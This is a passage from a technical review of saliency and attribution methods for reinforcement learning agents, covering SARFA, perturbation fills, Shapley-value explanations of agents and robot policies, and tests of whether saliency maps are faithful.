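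The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. With Δp = 0.9 and K = 0.1, the score is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. A feature therefore scores high only if altering it greatly lowers the chosen action's probability and causes little disturbance among the other actions.

In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, altering patch X does not change the probability of the first action, so Δp = 0 and the score is 0. Altering patch Y gives Δp = 0.665 − 0.422 = 0.243. The other two logits do not change, so D = 0 and K = 1, and the score is 2 × 0.243 / 1.243, or about 0.39. SARFA correctly ranks Y above X.

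Suppose that altering a third patch, Z, raises the third action's logit from 0 to 3 and leaves the others unchanged. The third action becomes the most likely, and the probability of the first falls to 0.245.

| Altered patch | New logits | Probability of first action | Squared change | Signed change in first output | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | – | – | – |
| X | 7, 6, 5 | 0.665 | 37.5 | −5 | 0 |
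| Y | 1, 1, 0 | 0.422 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.39 |
| Z | 2, 1, 3 | 0.245 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

The fifth column applies the object saliency formula to the logits as if they were Q-values. It gives Z a score of zero, although Z is the only patch whose removal would change the agent's preferred action. SARFA marks Z, but the relevance term lowers its score from 0.59 to 0.48, because D is about 0.83, which reduces K to 0.55.

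Whether that reduction is right depends on the question. If Z is an enemy that makes the third action dangerous, it explains why the agent didn't take that action. Similarly, the pawn on c6 may be irrelevant to the trap, but it helps explain why Stockfish chose that move over the other bishop move. SARFA is designed to find what supports the chosen action, and it scores features lower if they only rule out an alternative.

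Puri and colleagues intended their formula to give scores from 0 to 1, but it can also give negative scores. Altering a feature can raise the probability of the chosen action, which makes Δp negative. With Δp = −0.2 and K = 1, for example, the score is −0.5. Anyone who applies the method therefore needs a rule for such cases, such as setting the score to zero.

The score also depends on the units of the reward, because it applies a softmax to the Q-values, while a DQN agent just takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the Seaquest network from Wang and colleagues, the Q-values of the two best actions differ by 0.04 on average. If there are only two actions, the softmax turns that gap into probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and a patch that removes the gap scores only 0.02. If all the rewards were multiplied by 100, the same patch would score 0.65, even though an agent with Q-values 100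 times as large would play the same way.

### How SARFA did on chess, Go and Atari

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA most thoroughly on chess. They gave 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000 a set of 15 puzzles, some without a map and some with a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Squared change (Greydanus and colleagues) | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
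| Object saliency (Iyer and colleagues) | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The SARFA maps raised the success rate by almost 16 percentage points compared with no map, while the object saliency and squared-change maps lowered it. Puri and colleagues write that the object saliency maps were marginally better than no map, but their figures show the opposite. They observed that the squared-change maps often confused players by marking pieces that had no part in the solution.

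For a second test, three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in 100 puzzles, and the researchers compared SARFA's scores with the majority vote. SARFA reached an area under the curve of 0.92, which means, roughly, that a marked piece scored higher than an unmarked one 92 per cent of the time. The figure was still 0.92 after the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each position. The full formula also did better than either of its parts alone, and combining the parts with the harmonic mean worked better than using the average, the geometric mean or the minimum.

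These results are good for a teaching aid, but they are weaker evidence of how the program chooses its moves, because both tests compare the maps with human ideas of what matters. In the first test, a map that highlights the pieces involved in the winning move is also a strong hint. Stockfish, which played the moves in these tests, is also not a trained agent in the sense used here. It combines a formula for judging positions with a search through future moves. SARFA can still be applied to such a program because it needs only a score for each move. The researchers also show a similar map for Leela Zero, a chess agent that learned by reinforcement.

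Stockfish's search may explain why some of the chess maps highlight pieces that matter only on later moves. In one position, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7, and the map highlights a white rook and bishop as well as the queen. After the king takes the queen, the rook gives checkmate, and the bishop guards the king's only escape square. The scores for each move already include that continuation. In an Atari agent, information about later moves has to come from the network's own estimate.

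Puri and colleagues show examples for Go and Atari but no measurements. In the Go position, Black has to save three stones by attacking four white ones. SARFA marked the white group and the black stones around it, the squared score marked nearly every stone on the board, and object saliency marked only a few. For Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, they reused the trained agents, frames and blur of Greydanus and colleagues, so any difference between the maps comes from the score. The SARFA maps cover smaller regions, which the researchers count as an advantage, although smaller regions are not necessarily more accurate. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) later measured five methods and found SARFA the best at capturing preferences among actions, but not at capturing the value of the situation.

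### What to put in the gap

The formula for blending in a blurred copy also works with any other fill in place of A, such as a grey or black picture, random noise, or the game's bare background. Each fill removes a different kind of information and adds something that was not in the original input.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, compared a constant colour, noise and blur as ways to delete parts of an image. They used an optimiser to find the smallest deletion that would lower an image classifier's confidence in its answer. With a constant colour, the optimiser left the pole in one photograph intact and drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky, which misled the network just as well. Noise and constant colours cause such artefacts more easily than blur because they create hard contrasts. The survey *Explaining by Removing*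 (2020) lists blur as the option Fong and Vedaldi recommend. A perturbation map of an agent doesn't involve an optimiser, so this is less of a risk, but a hard-edged patch can still mislead the network by chance.

A weak blur leaves much of the information in place, and a very strong one turns the picture into a nearly uniform colour, as *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) points out. The effect also depends on the size of the object. A blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels practically deletes a white ball of 2 × 2 pixels on black, leaving only about 7 per cent of its brightness at the centre. The same blur changes nothing in the middle of a large area of one colour. A blur map will therefore tend to favour small objects and edges, and a region may be dark in the map simply because the image is uniform there.

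Filling with the background colour usually produces the most realistic frame, because a Ms. Pac-Man screen with one ghost fewer looks like a screen the game could show. But painting black on black has no effect, so this fill can never mark an empty space as important. Puri and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their chess maps. They remove pieces one at a time, so an open file or an empty square can't receive a score even when the move depends on it. Blur avoids this problem at the tunnel in Breakout's brick wall, where it smears brick colour into the gap. A blur map can therefore highlight the tunnel, which integrated gradients with a black baseline cannot do.

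Sometimes the input can be altered in ways that correspond to changes in the game. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) studied an agent that played a game with tanks, cities and forts, and whose input had a separate layer for each property. Setting a tank's pixels to zero in the tank layer removed the tank, and moving a unit's pixels from the friend layer to the enemy layer turned a friend into an enemy. The researchers drew a separate map for each kind of change. Such a map can show that the agent's estimate depends on which side a unit is on, while blurring the unit would show only that it matters in some way.

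The common fills produce images that the network never encountered in training. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object that the network's response to an image the game could not have produced may not be well defined. Puri and colleagues forbid removing a king in chess for this reason, but their blur can still almost erase the paddle in Pong.

The choice of fill affects how well a map predicts the agent's behavior. When Huber and colleagues made maps by painting patches black, the maps predicted behavior well when other parts of the screen were blacked out, but poorly when those parts were replaced with random noise. They had expected blur to be less sensitive to this choice, but maps made with blur predicted behavior well under noise and poorly under black. A perturbation map therefore describes how the agent responds to one kind of damage, and a region that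 stands out under two very different fills is a safer basis for a claim.

### Patch size and running time

Smaller patches give a finer map but require more runs. The number of patches is inversely proportional to the square of their width, so an 84 × 84 screen has 7,056 single-pixel patches but 1,764 patches of 2 × 2. Huber and colleagues measured 10.9 seconds per map for single pixels and 2.8 seconds for 2 × 2 patches on one graphics card. Blurring took about twice as long as painting the patches black. Maps made with blurred circles took 22.8 seconds at a radius of one pixel, 5.8 seconds at two pixels, and 0.3 seconds at ten.

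| Method | Runs per map |
|---|---|
| Blur at every fifth pixel, 80 × 80 frame | 257 |
| Blur at every pixel, 80 × 80 frame | 6,401 |
| Black patches of 2 × 2, 84 × 84 frame | 1,765 |
| Black single pixels, 84 × 84 frame | 7,057 |
| Object saliency with k objects | k + 1 |
| SARFA on a chess position | At most 31 |
| SARFA with blur at every fifth pixel, 80 × 80 frame | 257 |

The chess figure assumes a full board of 32 pieces with the two kings left in place, and it includes one run for the original position. SARFA adds almost no computation to any of these methods, since it only combines the outputs differently.

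A finer map isn't always better. If the network recognises a ball from any three of its four pixels, hiding the pixels one at a time will change its output very little, and the ball will look unimportant. A patch that covers the whole ball avoids this problem but may also cover part of the paddle. Huber and colleagues tried patch sizes from 1 to 10 and ranked them by how well the highest-scoring pixels restored the agent's output when all the others were hidden. Single pixels ranked highest for black patches, while a radius of two did better than a radius of one for blur.

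The same problem occurs with larger groups of pixels. If the score digits and the state of the brick wall give an agent the same information, hiding only one of them may have no effect because the network still has the other. Only a method that removes several inputs together can detect this redundancy.

### The latest frame or the whole stack

A DQN agent receives four frames at once, so the researcher also has to decide which to alter. Beylier and colleagues adapted the blur method to DQN agents, keeping the same mask and grid formula but altering only the latest frame. They also measured the change in the network's last hidden layer instead of its logits.

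Altering only the latest frame can make a moving object look less important than it is, because the older frames still show its path. If the ball was 10, 13 and 16 pixels from the left in the first three frames, the network can infer that it should now be near 19, even if the ball is blurred in the fourth. The score then measures how much the ball's appearance in the fourth frame adds to the information in the first three.

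Altering all four frames at the same point takes no extra runs, but a fast-moving ball may be under the patch in only one or two of them. To remove the ball completely, the researcher has to find and cover it in each frame, which is easiest with object saliency. Altering the four frames separately takes 1,025 runs on the 80 × 80 grid and gives four maps. A strong response to the ball in both the latest and the oldest frame would suggest that the network uses the ball's motion as well as its position.

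The problem is harder for agents with a memory, because the memory holds what the network has extracted from earlier frames and has no pixels to blur. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the contents of their agents' memory by 1 per cent and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. This is consistent with the agents relying on their memory of the ball's path at that moment, but the researchers point out that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance just then.

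## Measuring what an input contributes to a whole episode

All the scores so far measure an input's effect on the network's output for a single observation. An input's importance for the next action can differ from its importance for the result of the episode. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of an agent that plans the shortest route through a city. At one junction, the left and right turns lead to routes of equal length, and the agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. The sign fully determines the action but doesn't affect the length of the journey.

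Each action changes the inputs that follow, so a small deviation can grow. In Pong, for example, a shifted paddle can alter the rest of a rally. Later steps can also correct an early error. If a robot's gripper drifts away from a cup, the robot can see the gap in the next camera image and correct its course. To measure how much an input matters to the result, a researcher therefore needs a closed-loop test, which means altering the input, letting the agent act until the episode ends, and comparing the result with that of an unaltered episode.

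### Sharing credit among inputs

Redundant inputs look unimportant when the researcher removes them one at a time, even if the agent then plays on to the end of the episode. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it has input A, input B or both, and 0 if it has neither. Removing only A leaves the score at 1, and so does removing only B, so each input seems to contribute nothing even though the agent fails when both are removed.

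Shapley values solve this problem by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Whichever of A and B arrives first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

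For n inputs, let v(C) be the score when the agent has only the inputs in the set C. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every set C that does not contain i, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in C arrive before i. The second is what i adds when it arrives. In the example, φ for A is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

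Shapley proved that no other division of credit meets all four of these conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the score with all the inputs and the score with none. Two inputs that always add the same amount must get equal shares, and an input that never adds anything must get zero. If a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its shares must be the same weighted sum of their shares.

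Even with these conditions, Shapley values are not a complete description. If the agent needed both A and B to succeed, each would again get one half, although the two inputs would now be indispensable instead of interchangeable. Removing one input at a time separates the two cases, since each input scores 0 when they are interchangeable and 1 when both are needed.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

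Anyone who applies Shapley values to an agent has to decide which score to divide among the inputs and what it means for an input to be missing. *ReShap* (2026) points out that a trained policy's output is generally undefined when some inputs are absent. Beechey and colleagues answer both questions in a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). They fill in missing inputs by averaging over the situations the agent visits that match the known inputs, weighted by how often it visits them.

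The fuller version, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) set out in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, has three targets, each with its own function v(C) for a situation s:

- **Behaviour** is the probability that the agent takes action a. Here v(C) is the average probability of a over the situations that match s on the inputs in C.
- **Outcome** is the return that the agent earns from s onward. Here v(C) is the expected return if the agent follows this averaged policy whenever it is in s, and its normal policy everywhere else.
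- **Prediction** is the estimate of the return. Here v(C) is the average value estimate over the matching situations.

Several earlier studies had computed Shapley values for an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues argued in 2023 that these scores do not explain performance, because they ignore how the agent would act without the input. Their first example is a small grid where the best move is always north. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 at the goal, so the return is 8 from the two bottom squares and 9 from the two above them. If the agent's position is unknown, the average estimate is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the estimate to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would go north and get 8 whether or not it knew the coordinate, so the coordinate contributes nothing to its performance.

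The second example is noughts and crosses. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value estimate is 0 in every position. Every square therefore gets a prediction score of 0, including the two squares where the opponent threatens to complete a line. The outcome scores are highest for those two squares, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block.

The argument is convincing, and it also applies to a blur map of the value output.

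### A worked example

Beechey and colleagues calculate the outcome scores for a grid of five squares. The agent starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. Square 2 is east of square 1, and the path from square 2 to the goal runs north through squares 3 and 4. The agent never visits the fifth square. Each move, including a move into a wall, gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 10. The best policy is to go east from square 1 and north from the others. The inputs are the coordinates x and y. Squares 1 and 2 have the same y, and squares 2, 3 and 4 have the same x.

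On average, the agent spends one-seventh of its steps in square 1 and two-sevenths in each of squares 2, 3 and 4. When it is in square 1 and knows neither coordinate, the averaged policy goes east with probability 1/7 and otherwise walks north into a wall. The agent therefore needs seven attempts on average to reach square 2. The return from square 2 is 7, so the return from square 1 is −7 + 7 = 0.

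If the agent receives only y, it must be in square 1 or square 2, and it visits square 2 twice as often as square 1. It therefore goes east with probability 1/3, needs three attempts on average and earns an average of 4. If it receives only x, it must be in square 1, so it goes east at once and earns 6. The table also gives the scores for behaviour and prediction, calculated from the same visit frequencies.

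| Known in square 1 | Probability of east | Return earned | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| y only | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| x and y | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Shapley value of x** | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| **Shapley value of y** | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

The x-coordinate has eight times as much influence as y on the next action but only twice as much on the return. Knowing y still leaves the agent more likely to go the wrong way, but it cuts the expected number of attempts from seven to three, which is most of the possible reduction. The prediction scores have the opposite sign to the return scores because both coordinates show that the agent is far from the goal, which lowers the estimate, while knowing them helps the agent get there.

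An input can also reduce the return. In square 2, the agent earns 6.83 if it knows nothing and 6.5 if it knows only y, because y suggests that it might be in square 1, where east is correct. The Shapley value of y there is about −0.17.

These figures measure the effect of hiding the inputs in one square only. Once the agent leaves that square, it sees everything again and can recover. The 2023 paper also has a global version that hides the inputs in every square. In that version, x contributes 1.43 to the return and y contributes 0.64, averaged over the squares the agent visits.

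Outcome scores count only an input's effect on the agent's choices. A headwind may halve the return, but if the best action is the same with and without it, the wind reading scores zero. Results other than the return can also be worth explaining. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the return with a measure of a recurring habit, such as a warehouse robot's tendency to speed towards people, but they have not yet implemented the method.

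Researchers also have to interpret the scores, and they can get it wrong. In a 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues found negative outcome scores for two unopened squares that hid mines in a Minesweeper position. They suspected that seeing a square as unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, and the behaviour scores supported this. In the same paper, they gave a plausible account of why one coordinate mattered more than the other in a taxi game, then found that they had accidentally swapped the two.

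### Credit for an input the agent never reads

SVERL fills in missing inputs from the known ones, so it can credit an input that the agent does not use. Beechey and colleagues describe a car that passes two road signs. The first shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the second shows a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. Suppose the car's policy uses only the arrow, so the car turns right at the first sign.

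If nothing is known, the car could be at either sign, so the probability of turning right is 0.5. If only the distance, 10 miles, is revealed, the car must be at the first sign, where it turns right, so the probability rises to 1. Revealing only the arrow has the same effect. The arrow and the distance therefore get 0.25 each, although changing the distance would never change what the car does.

The alternative is to draw the missing inputs independently of the known ones. With the distance fixed at 10 miles, the arrow then still points right only half the time, so the car turns right with probability 0.5, no more often than when no inputs are known.

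| How the missing input is filled in | Nothing known | Arrow only | Distance only | Both | Credit to arrow | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From matching situations | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independently | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Independent filling correctly identifies which inputs the car uses, but it invents a sign that points left and shows 10 miles. No such sign exists on the route, so a neural network's response to it may be meaningless. For this reason, Beechey and colleagues mostly fill in from matching situations. They add that a trained network tends to use all its inputs to some degree, so few inputs are truly irrelevant.

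The same dispute appears in the wider literature on Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a medical model that uses body mass index but not weight. Filling in missing features from matching cases still gives some credit to weight, because weight carries information about body mass index. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice of method depends on the application, since filling in from matching cases describes relationships in the data, while the alternative describes the model.

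Independent filling is better for showing which inputs an agent uses, provided that the combinations it creates are not too strange. In games, objects often move together, as the ball and the opponent's paddle do in Pong, so filling in from matching frames could credit the opponent's paddle with the ball's influence on the agent.

Redundant inputs also dilute each other's scores. If three inputs carry the same information and any one of them is enough, each gets a third of the credit, so important information can look minor because it appears in several inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly objects that the scores depend on which redundant inputs the analyst chooses to include.

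### Making the computation affordable

The number of input sets doubles with every additional input. Eight inputs have 256 sets, while 36 have about 69 billion, and SVERL needs an average over the agent's situations for each one. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the enumeration by training networks to predict the results. Their method, FastSVERL, has two stages for behaviour:

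1. A first network receives a situation with some inputs replaced by an impossible value and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. It can't know the hidden inputs, so the guess that minimises its squared error is the average over the matching situations, which is v(C).
2. A second network learns to output the Shapley values of all the inputs at once. Training adjusts these values until the scores of the inputs in any set C add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the score with no inputs. A final correction spreads any remaining error equally so that the total is right.

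Outcome scores need another network that learns the return under the altered policy. After training, the second network can explain a new situation in a single pass.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight inputs and 53 situations, where they could compute the exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 at every stage. That is accurate enough to identify the main inputs, but typical errors could still be nearly 0.1, which would be large compared with a Shapley value of 0.25. Errors in the first network also made the second less accurate.

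In the largest version, with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion situations, the two networks took about 1.2 million and 0.7 million training updates to converge, roughly as many as with 24 inputs. Nobody can compute the exact values at that size to check whether the networks' outputs are correct.

A variant drops the first network. Whenever training the second network requires v(C), the program picks one matching situation at random and uses the agent's action probability there. Each sample is noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small game, this halved the total training time and gave results as good as those from training with exact values.

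Even so, 36 inputs are far fewer than the 28,224 numbers that the 2013 DQN receives. Two screen frames also rarely match exactly on a large set of pixels, so the agent's past experience may contain no matching situation. Grouping pixels into objects, or treating a whole image as a single input, is more practical.

### Phases and inputs in robot policies

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) apply Shapley values to groups of inputs over entire robot episodes. They study OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy. This type of policy is a network that receives camera images, the robot's joint state and a written instruction and outputs movements. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight movements at a time before it processes its inputs again. They test it on ten tasks each from the Spatial, Object and Goal groups of LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated manipulation tasks.

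For each task, the method has five steps:

1. Record one successful run with all inputs intact.
2. Divide the run into phases at the points where the robot's movements change sharply, and shift each boundary to the nearest moment when the policy receives new inputs. Most tasks have four or five phases.
3. Treat each combination of a phase and an input type as one block. There are four types (an external camera, a camera on the wrist, the joint state and the instruction), so five phases give 20 blocks.
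4. Restart the task from the same position and replace the inputs in some of the blocks. An average image takes the place of a camera picture, an average joint state the place of the real one, and an empty text the place of the instruction.
5. Let the robot act to the end, and record a 1 for success or a 0 for failure.

The intact inputs come from the current scene, not from the recording. If a missing image in the first phase makes the robot miss the cup, the camera in the second phase shows the missed cup. The score therefore includes both the harm from an input missing early on and any later recovery.

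Kim and Park estimate the Shapley values from 128 random orders of the blocks. For 20 blocks this takes 2,688 runs, while trying every combination would take more than a million. In artificial test games with known answers, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the highest-scoring input type changed at least once from one phase to the next. In the Spatial tasks, the wrist camera mattered most early on and the joint state later. In the Object tasks, the external camera became more important towards the end. In the Goal tasks, the instruction was prominent early on, but the wrist camera and joint state mattered more later.

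The count of 25 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because noise alone would produce many such changes. If the four input types were ranked at random in each of five phases, the same type would come first in all five in only about one task in 256. However, the rankings were fairly stable when Kim and Park used grey images, blur or noise instead of the average image, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 between the resulting scores.

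### Testing the rankings on complete runs

Kim and Park then used complete runs to compare their ranking with four others. In the deletion test, they replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured how much the success rate fell. In the insertion test, they kept only those blocks and measured how much success returned. In both tests, a higher score indicates a better ranking.

| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
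|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all blocks | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Immediate sensitivity did much better than chance, so an input's effect on the next action is a useful guide to its importance for the result. Running the episode to the end did better still, scoring 0.810 against 0.670, a gap that statistical uncertainty does not explain. Most of that gain seems to come from the complete runs rather than the Shapley formula, because removing one block at a time scored 0.780, which was not clearly different from the full method. The full method clearly beat one-at-a-time removal on insertion, where redundancy should matter most, but all the insertion scores were low. It did not clearly beat Shapley values computed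 separately within each phase on either test.

Since a Shapley value cannot show whether two blocks are interchangeable or both necessary, Kim and Park also measured interactions between an earlier block i and a later block j:

I = v(both) − v(i only) − v(j only) + v(neither)

with the same set of other blocks intact in all four terms, averaged over many such sets. If either of two inputs is enough, I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the agent needs both, I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. Among the pairs with negative interactions, replacing the earlier block raised the average contribution of the later one from 0.025 to 0.082. That rise largely follows from how the researchers chose the pairs, because a negative interaction means that each block matters more without the other. In fresh runs with 38 of the strongest such pairs, the interaction was still negative but small, at −0.066.

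Among the redundant pairs of input blocks that Kim and Park examined, the later block compensated for the missing earlier one in about 81 per cent of cases, and in about 63 per cent it did so without the arm returning to its original path. A robot can therefore move quite differently after losing an input and still complete the task, so a large change in its movements does not prove that the input was necessary.

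The study is limited to one policy in simulation, and the phases come from a single successful run per task. Average images and empty instructions may also be unlike anything in the policy's training data, just as blurred frames are unlike anything Atari agents are trained on.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding about instructions with a separate experiment, which removed the instruction from the same policy's input for the whole episode. The policy still succeeded in 83.2 per cent of the Spatial trials and 98.2 per cent of the Object trials, but in only 10.0 per cent of the Goal trials. The Goal tasks all share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task, whereas in the other two groups the scene is usually enough to identify it.

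Fang and colleagues then gave the policy new instructions for familiar scenes. The policy carried out the new instruction in 0.4 per cent of trials and the task it had learned for that scene in 78.6 per cent. The standard tasks cannot reveal this failure, because their instructions match what the robot has already learned to do in each scene.

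## Checking that a map reflects the trained network

A saliency map is faithful if it accurately reflects how the network behaves on a given input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that this definition leaves much unspecified. Researchers have turned it into many different measures, and two of them can rank the same pair of maps in opposite order. A single score therefore cannot show that a map is faithful, but several simple checks can expose a bad map before anyone tries to interpret it.

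### Randomising the weights

Everything an agent has learned is in its weights. If a researcher replaces the weights with random numbers and the map stays the same, the map cannot show what the agent has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test for image classifiers. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down to the first, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own and got similar results.

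Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

With integrated gradients, a bird in one photograph remained recognisable in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The image remains visible because the formula multiplies the gradient term by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which depends on the input and not on the network. Adebayo and colleagues found this effect strongest for images with an empty background, as many Atari screens have. With a black baseline, even a map of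 an untrained Pong agent would outline the ball and the paddles.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new classifier, which can only memorise the shuffled labels. If a method gives similar maps for this classifier and one trained on the correct labels, its maps do not reflect the relationship between images and labels. Games have no labels to shuffle, so this test has no direct counterpart for agents.

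A map can pass the weight test and still be wrong. If a faithful map changes when the weights change, its negative changes too, even though it marks exactly the wrong pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore treats the test as necessary but not sufficient.

Whether a method passes the weight test depends partly on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained classifiers on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the test before, passed it here. Its maps marked the right object and differed clearly from those of a random network. For agents, the obvious next step is to run the test on the Seaquest networks that Rosynski and colleagues trained.

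### Deletion and insertion scores

If a map ranks pixels correctly, hiding the highest-ranked ones should change the output most. In a deletion test, the researcher hides pixels in order of importance, a few at a time, and records the output after each step. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the pixels in the same order. The area under the resulting curve summarises each test in one number. A good map has a small deletion area, because the output falls early, and a large insertion area, because it recovers early. (The deletion score of Kim and Park runs the other way, because it measures lost success.)

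Suppose the output for a Breakout screen is 1, with the ball contributing 0.7, the paddle 0.2, the bricks 0.1 and the background 0. Map A ranks the four regions in that order, and map B ranks them in reverse. For simplicity, each region covers a quarter of the screen.

| Regions revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.775 |
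| Map B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.225 |

The area is the average height of the curve. For map A, the average heights of the four steps are 0.35, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, and their mean is 0.775. A random order would score 0.5 on average. The deletion areas are 0.225 for map A and 0.775 for map B, so here both tests rank the two maps in the same order.

Deletion and insertion tests can disagree about which map is better when two inputs carry the same information. A deletion test removes the inputs a map marks and measures how far the agent's output falls. An insertion test adds those inputs to a blank frame and measures how far the output rises. Suppose an agent's value estimate is 0 for a blank frame and 10 for the full frame, of which 6 depends on how much of the wall is left and 4 on the ball. The agent can read the state of the wall from either the bricks or the score digits. One map marks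 only the digits and another marks only the ball. Deleting the digits leaves the estimate at 10 because the bricks are still visible, while deleting the ball lowers it to 6, so the deletion test favors the ball map. Inserting the digits raises the estimate from 0 to 6, while inserting the ball raises it to 4, so the insertion test favors the digit map.

| Region marked | Output with the region hidden | Output with only the region visible |
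|---|---|---|
| Score digits | 10 | 6 |
| Ball | 6 | 4 |

The map that marks the ball scores better on deletion because hiding the digits doesn't change the output, but the map that marks the digits scores better on insertion because the digits alone restore more of the output than the ball does. Both results are correct, but they support different claims about the agent.

### Frames unlike the training data

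Deletion and insertion hide far more of the screen than a single blurred patch does, so the output may change because the screen looks strange, even if the hidden pixels were unimportant. Huber and colleagues found this problem in their Atari agents, some of which gave a completely hidden screen a higher Q-value than the real one. For those agents, the insertion curve ends lower than it starts, so a map that restores the true output early gets a smaller area under the curve instead of a larger one.

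A more realistic fill reduces the problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes how fixed fill values can distort these scores, which led researchers to develop replacements closer to real data. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) takes the fill from each game's background. For Seaquest, the fill is a picture of the empty sea with the background of the oxygen bar.

Another approach removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images and trains a new model on what remains. Because the new model is trained on the altered images, they are not unfamiliar to it, and if it performs much worse, the removed pixels carried useful information. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several methods did about as well as random rankings in this test. The test is less suitable for agents because a new agent would visit different situations and could learn to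 rely on other cues. Its score would show whether the pixels are useful for the game, not whether the original agent used them.

*Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) corrects for the general damage caused by masking by subtracting the average effect of random masks. If hiding the marked region lowers the log probability of the chosen action by 0.9, and random masks lower it by 0.6, the region's corrected effect is 0.3. This correction takes little extra work and would improve almost any deletion test, though a random mask may not disturb the network in the same way as one that covers an object.

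### The hint-pixel experiment

Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary trained agent, so Greydanus and colleagues built agents for which they knew part of it. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame and used the brightness of these pixels to encode a strong expert agent's most probable action. One group of agents learned to predict the expert's policy from these frames. A control group learned the same task from frames with random values in the hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself.

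The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when every agent scored at or above human level. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The blur maps differed clearly in all three games. Maps for the agents with real hints highlighted the hint pixels, while maps for the control agents highlighted the game. In some frames, the maps for the agents with real hints also highlighted the ball.

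This is good evidence that the blur method can find a small feature that an agent relies on heavily. However, Greydanus and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not report scrambling the hints during play, which would have shown how far each agent depended on them. The hints are also easy to detect because they stay in one place, away from the other objects, and give the answer directly. It is much harder to find out whether an agent uses the ball or the paddle when the two are almost touching.

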